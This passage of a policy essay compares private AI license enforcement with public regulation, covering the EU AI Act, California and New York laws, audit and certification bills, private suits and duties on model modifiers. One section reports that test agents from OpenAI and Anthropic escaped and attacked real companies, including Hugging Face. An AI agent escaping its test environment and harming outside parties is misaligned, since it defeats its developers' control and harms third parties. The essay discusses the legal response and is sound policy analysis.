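The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

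The Act requires these fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A California court would probably refuse to enforce the hypothetical license's $1 million payment because it is a penalty, but the state's legislature can set a penalty of the same amount.

California and New York have passed laws regulating large developers. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws are aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. A hospital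 that fine-tunes one has no duties under them, so they leave much the same gap as the AI Act.

Both the California statute and the hypothetical license require incident reports. Under the license, a deployer who hides an incident risks only a lawsuit from a foundation that will probably never hear about it. California can penalize a developer that hides one, and the law protects the developer's employees if they report serious dangers.

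### Stopping a model before it does harm

Someone who sues over a license usually has to wait for a breach, and by then a dangerous model may already have done damage. The European Commission can intervene sooner because providers must report a very powerful model once they know it will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. Refusing any of these requests can lead to a fine.

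The Commission can order a model off the market before it opens a formal case if it has initial evidence that the provider broke the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A US foundation asking for an injunction would instead have to show irreparable injury to itself.

These powers are much stronger against closed models than against open-weight ones. If the Commission orders OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI can switch it off for every European customer that day. If it orders Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot can do little more than take down its own download page. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling it, but Moonshot can't disable copies that people have already downloaded, so the useful time to intervene with open weights is before release.

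### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The first test of the Commission's powers may depend on whether the Act applies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings over the escaped agents could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened proceedings and was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Some lawyers argue that it can't act because both incidents happened during testing.

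The Act has two exclusions that might apply. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the second exclusion to research aimed at making a product, which helps the companies.

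Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), written before the incidents, argues for a narrow reading of the first exclusion, because a company that also plans to sell a model isn't developing it only for science. Apollo Research accepts that training and experiments before deployment fall outside the Act, but argues that deployment can include a company's own internal use. On that view, much would depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were already using the models in their own work when the tests took place.

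The Commission might also argue that the exception for real-world testing applies because agents attacking real companies had left the laboratory. The companies could reply that they never planned a real-world test. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess their models' risks properly. No court has ruled on any of these arguments. California's law is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

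This dispute shows that regulators can face jurisdictional problems too. But if the companies win, the EU can amend the Act, whereas a foundation has no way to extend a license to a developer that is testing its own model.

### Could a government ban a dangerous open-weight model?

A ban would be the strongest response to a developer that attaches no safety terms. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered restrictions that would have effectively barred American companies from using several Chinese developers' models without a license. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general ban but supports compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether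 open or closed.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and many other harmful things even though some criminals get them anyway. He would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment and would rely on hosting sites and cloud companies to make the ban work.

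Both views are partly right because they concern different users. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of hospitals, banks and most startups, because their lawyers would notice it. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker who saved a copy before the ban or found one abroad. A ban might therefore be enough if the main worry is careless companies, but not if a single terrorist with a copy could cause a catastrophe.

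The Drupal founder proposes a sensible test for blocking a release. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the model to another country. By July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected one to be eventually. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that the instructions would have worked or that they weren't available elsewhere.

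### Where regulators are weak too

Regulators can't easily reach every deployer either. The table compares a foundation's position with the AI Act for the four hypothetical deployers. The parts of the Act relevant to them are mostly its rules on AI products and services, not its duties for model providers.

| Deployer | Foundation enforcing the license | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, a US company that clicked "accept" | Has a contract claim | Can apply if A's product or its output reaches the EU |
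| B, a US company that used a mirror site | Probably has no claim unless copyright covers the weights | Can apply on the same basis as for A |
| C, a foreign company with a modified model | Has a claim only if C accepted the terms or copyright covers the weights | Can apply on the same basis, but C probably isn't a model provider |
| D, an anonymous user | Can't find D | Exempts purely personal, nonprofessional use |

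The Act's biggest advantage is that it applies to B and C regardless of where they got the file or what came with it. Neither approach does much about D. Police could search D's computer under ordinary criminal law if they had evidence of a crime and knew who D was.

A government's fine can also be harder to collect abroad than a private debt, because US state laws on foreign judgments exclude fines. The EU can instead bar a company from its market, but that only deters companies that want European customers.

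Regulators are slow as well. The AI Act dates from June 2024, but more than two years passed before the Commission could fine a provider of a general-purpose model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and the Commission sent its requests in October. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. GPL enforcers also prefer to talk first, but they can't impose a fine if the talks fail.

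The AI Office may not have enough people for the job. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there work on AI safety. That is more than any license enforcer has, but few for supervising the world's largest technology companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

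Politics can restrain a regulator in ways that would hardly affect a private lawsuit, such as one brought by a foundation against a deployer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as he said it had already done with the EU's rules for digital markets. The Commission therefore has to consider a possible trade dispute when it investigates OpenAI.

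Companies may also capture a regulator, so that it serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. MacCarthy describes a voluntary US safety review that apparently excludes open-weight models, and thinks an industry campaign led by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies was partly responsible. This is evidence of successful lobbying but doesn't prove capture. Large developers may instead welcome rules that only they can afford to follow. The Drupal founder worries that such rules could protect the biggest labs from competition without making anyone safer. A foundation funded by its members would face similar pressure, and fewer outsiders could examine its decisions.

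### Private terms are faster, but who chose them?

A developer can publish new terms on the day it releases a model. If researchers discovered a dangerous use in March, an April release could forbid it, perhaps before a legislature had held its first hearing. The terms can also accompany the file to countries that have no AI law. They might require a hospital in such a country to keep the model's safeguards, even though its own government does not. A court there might not enforce that requirement, but a cautious hospital could still follow it.

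The same speed lets a few people at one company make rules for users around the world without asking them. The European Parliament and the governments of the EU's member states had to approve the AI Act. A provider facing a fine can see the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply, and can go to court. Deployers don't vote on a license, but they can refuse it, which gives the terms some legitimacy. A patient whose hospital accepts the license doesn't have that choice, and if the developer permits a use that harms the patient, the foundation can't act because no license term has been broken.

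## Could legislation give private enforcers the powers they lack?

Private enforcers lack several powers only because the law doesn't grant them. A legislature could dictate license terms, authorize private overseers, let private groups sue over unsafe deployment, or place duties directly on people who modify models. California has experimented with several of these.

### Telling licensors what to put in a license

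California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put a hidden label in the output that identifies the system. The legislature used the license to stop developers' customers from switching the labels off. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that developers must make licensees promise to keep the labels working, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled them.

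That version lasted about eight weeks. Senate Bill 1000 replaced it on September 30, 2026, with immediate effect. Under the current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the process is:

1. When a developer licenses its system, it tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send it a notice.
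3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies. It must report to the developer which it did.
4. If the developer gets no report, or the licensee admits that it did neither, the developer must inform California's Attorney General.

A licensee therefore has about a week to comply after the developer discovers the problem. The licensee's duty now comes from the statute, so it shouldn't matter whether copyright covers the weights or whether the developer lost money. But the Act no longer dictates a license term. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), says the legislature wanted the Act to fit "common licensing practices". It doesn't specify which practices, but a duty to revoke would have been awkward for a developer that had released its model under an irrevocable license,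 as BigScience did.

The Act reaches few of the deployers that a license foundation would struggle with. Developers don't have to monitor anyone, and they need to act only against licensees they can identify, which excludes Deployer D, the anonymous user. Deployer B, which used a mirror site, may not count as a licensee. The labels don't apply to text, and they don't stop anyone from using a model for fraud or weapons. Even so, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill made developers police their customers.

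Private groups can't sue under the Act. Morgan Lewis reports that the Attorney General and other public lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so a developer that ignored a known violation for 30 days might owe $150,000. A foundation could still send the developer evidence about a named licensee, which would make it hard for the developer to deny knowing about the violation. From January 2027, the foundation could also write to hosting sites, which will then be prohibited from knowingly offering systems that lack the labels. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), published two months after the Act took effect, mentions no enforcement action.

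Officials could also review a model's license before release, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, suggested in 2024. Its main recommendation that year was to monitor the risks of open weights without restricting them yet. A review could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model under the MIT license, something no private enforcer can do. But approval wouldn't give the licensor a copyright or make a deployer accept the terms, so the approved license could be as hard to enforce as any other. Developers might also argue that requiring permission to publish weights violates the US Constitution's protection of free speech, and no court is known to have settled that question.

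### Licensing private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed giving private bodies official authority over developers. A government commission would license several competing bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (claims for compensation for wrongful harm) if the harm came from someone else's misuse of its model.

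If a customer of a certified developer used the developer's model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the customer but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certification. The protection also wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced tort claims over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

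Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a developer likewise can't answer for everything people do with a general-purpose model. He also doubts that judges and juries without technical expertise should write the first safety standards by ruling on one accident at a time.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid a lax overseer. Ball admits that this is a "blunt instrument", and it may be too blunt to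 use. If one body had certified the three largest developers, the commission might hesitate to expose all three to lawsuits because of a failure at one.

The bargain could also leave victims uncompensated. If the fraudster has spent the pensioners' money, they would have nobody else to sue. Ball considers milder versions, in which the protection would apply only below a certain amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

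Open-weight models fit the scheme badly. Ball acknowledges that their developers usually can't monitor use or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. He also thinks any liability rule would in practice make these developers liable no matter how careful they were, because they could always have been safer by keeping the weights closed. So they would have a strong reason to seek certification but could promise relatively little in return. Ball suggests that open models might have their own standards. One could require the developer to attach safety terms and pay a foundation to enforce them. That would give developers a reason not to drop the terms, although it wouldn't improve the foundation's legal claim against a deployer.

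### What happened to the bills

An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a similar bargain. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, it would have let private organizations certify AI systems and could have protected the developers of certified models in court. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer or deployer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so certification is evidence of care but doesn't give immunity from liability. The organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the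 fee can't depend on the result.

Newsom signed a companion bill the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the bill requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, unregistered people may not carry out audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

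Another objection concerned expertise. The version legislators considered in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's view that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as health care, banking and cybersecurity. The final law dropped the commission and requires the agency to consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

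Compulsory audits have been harder to pass in California. The committee's analysis lists several bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including Senate Bill 53, the state's law on catastrophic risks. Industry groups had argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no common standards. California's two new laws partly address that objection.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois nevertheless signed a law in July 2026 requiring major developers to undergo an independent audit every year. According to the committee's analysis, the bill covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and lets auditors see all the materials they reasonably need. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill that would do something similar nationally.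 Under the draft, a federal center would license the auditors, review their findings and refer violations to the US Attorney General.

The Illinois law gives private auditors access that a foundation could otherwise get only through a contract or a lawsuit. But the developer hires the auditor to report on the developer itself. A company that downloads a model and removes its safeguards would need an audit only if it were also a large developer.

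### Letting private groups sue

A legislature could solve the standing problem by specifying who may sue over unsafe deployment. California has already done this for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that the state's 2025 law on these chatbots includes a private right to sue. An injured person can seek an injunction and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed minimum helps people whose losses are hard to measure, but a foundation can't use the law unless it has been injured itself.

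The US False Claims Act goes further by paying people to sue on the government's behalf. It covers fraud against the federal government, such as a hospital billing a public health program for treatment it never gave. A private person, often an employee, files a complaint under seal. The Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The person who sued generally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, or 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

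In the 2024 fiscal year, the Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act, including over $2.4 billion from cases that private people started. They filed 979 new cases that year.

A similar law for AI could help most with obtaining information, because a share of the penalty would give engineers a reason to report what their company does internally. But the payout would have to be large enough to outweigh the risk of being fired. A 25% share of Senate Bill 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $250,000 before legal fees, and losing a job at a leading AI company might cost an engineer more than that. If the penalty were instead 3% of revenue, even a 15% share would come to €45 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion.

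The False Claims Act also shows how to get around the US rules on standing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed such suits in federal court because the Act assigns part of the government's claim to the person suing. Congress couldn't simply let a foundation sue over every unsafe deployment, because the Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people who have suffered no concrete harm can't sue in federal court merely because a statute says they can. A federal AI law would be safer from a standing challenge if the deployer owed the penalty to the government and the foundation sued for part of it. California's courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so the state legislature has more freedom.

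Even this approach is open to constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that private suits under the False Claims Act violate the Constitution because they let someone the government never appointed exercise its power. The ruling was unusual, and other courts had upheld the suits.

A financial reward would bring back the danger of over-enforcement, which California has experienced. Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under the state's Unfair Competition Law, even if they had lost nothing. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from many small businesses over minor violations. Voters responded by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, a rule that LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, must now satisfy. The False Claims Act has a better safeguard because the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss a bad case. An AI law could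 give an attorney general the same power and reserve rewards for serious violations.

A private right to sue could cover Deployer B as easily as Deployer A, since neither would need to have accepted a license. Collecting from Deployer C, the foreign company, might be harder than under a contract, because a foreign court could treat a share of a public penalty as a fine and refuse to enforce it. Deployer D would remain out of reach unless someone who knew D came forward.

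### Regulating people who modify models

A statute would still have to define what a private group could sue over. It could make it unlawful to deploy a modified model without adequate safeguards, regardless of the model's license. Williams and colleagues examine how such a rule could cover the dangerous cases without burdening everyone who fine-tunes a model.

Research has found that most of the techniques studied for modifying a model improved its test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A threshold based on computing power, like the EU's, will therefore miss many changes that make a model more capable.

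Williams and colleagues sketch a test based mainly on what the modifier knew. A person or company would have duties if the original model was already subject to regulation and either of these was true:

- They significantly altered its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
- They had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. For example, the original developer might have warned against it.

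They would have to register with a public authority and explain what they had changed and how they planned to use the model. They would also have to show that the modified model was acceptably safe, perhaps because they had added new safeguards or confined it to a restricted environment.

A rule based on knowledge would clearly cover a company that removes a powerful model's safeguards and sells the result. The hospital whose model went from refusing 97% of dangerous requests to refusing 91% is a harder case. If it never tested the new version, it could say that it didn't know about the change, so the rule could discourage testing. The law could avoid this by requiring a basic safety test before anyone offers a modified version of a very capable model to the public.

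The main practical problem is the number of modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many apparently modified versions of others. They also report that the number of organizations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. They worry that small companies might leave the market, or decide they can safely ignore the law because the regulator will never get to them.

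They also found few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. They recommend issuing voluntary guidance and monitoring harms before deciding whether to impose direct duties. This is sensible for ordinary harms, which happen often enough to study, but less reassuring for catastrophes, because there may be no clear evidence of the danger until one happens.

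A foundation could help an understaffed regulator by downloading modified models from public sites, testing them and reporting the ones whose makers hadn't registered. If the statute also let the foundation sue, it could bring those cases itself without relying on a license.

### Who should decide which uses are bad?

Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that most AI license terms are enforceable, think statutes should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, instead of leaving the choice to private companies. They see advantages in the current terms being weak, because developers who could enforce whatever they wrote could discourage honest research and keep out competitors.

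By this standard, direct duties on modifiers are the best of the designs, because a legislature decides what is forbidden and the rule applies to every model. California's labeling rules also qualify. A private right to sue would qualify if the statute defined the violation, but not if it told courts to enforce any license term a developer chose. Ball's proposal fits least well, because private bodies would write the standards and the commission would mostly judge whether those bodies were competent.

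The San Francisco City Attorney's suit over sexual images supports Henderson and Lemley's argument, because it relied on a state statute. But their approach depends on a legislature acting in time, and licenses can change much faster than statutes. Legislatures could reduce the delay by enacting a general duty and letting a regulator update the details. A private body could still propose the updates and test whether deployers followed them.

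Legislators could instead fix the licenses by creating a property right in model weights, as the Chinese scholar Liao proposes. If this right worked like copyright, it would bind Deployers B and C even though they never accepted any terms, and its owner could transfer it to a foundation. In the US, Congress would probably have to create the right, because federal copyright law could preempt a similar one under state law.

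The right would strengthen every term in a license, including those unrelated to safety. A developer could use it to stop others from training competing models or to charge hosts. The developer could also sue a researcher who removed a model's safeguards to study how they worked, or threaten one who planned to publish embarrassing test results. The EU's database right is a cautionary example. In 2005, nine years after the right was created, the European Commission found no proof that it had led companies to produce more databases.

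A property right in model weights also would not make developers want safety terms. A developer that owned its weights could still release them under a permissive license. A legislature could limit the right to enforcing a fixed list of safety terms, exempt good-faith research, and forbid using the right against competitors. But if lawmakers can agree on that list, they could bind all deployers to it directly, without giving anyone ownership of the weights.
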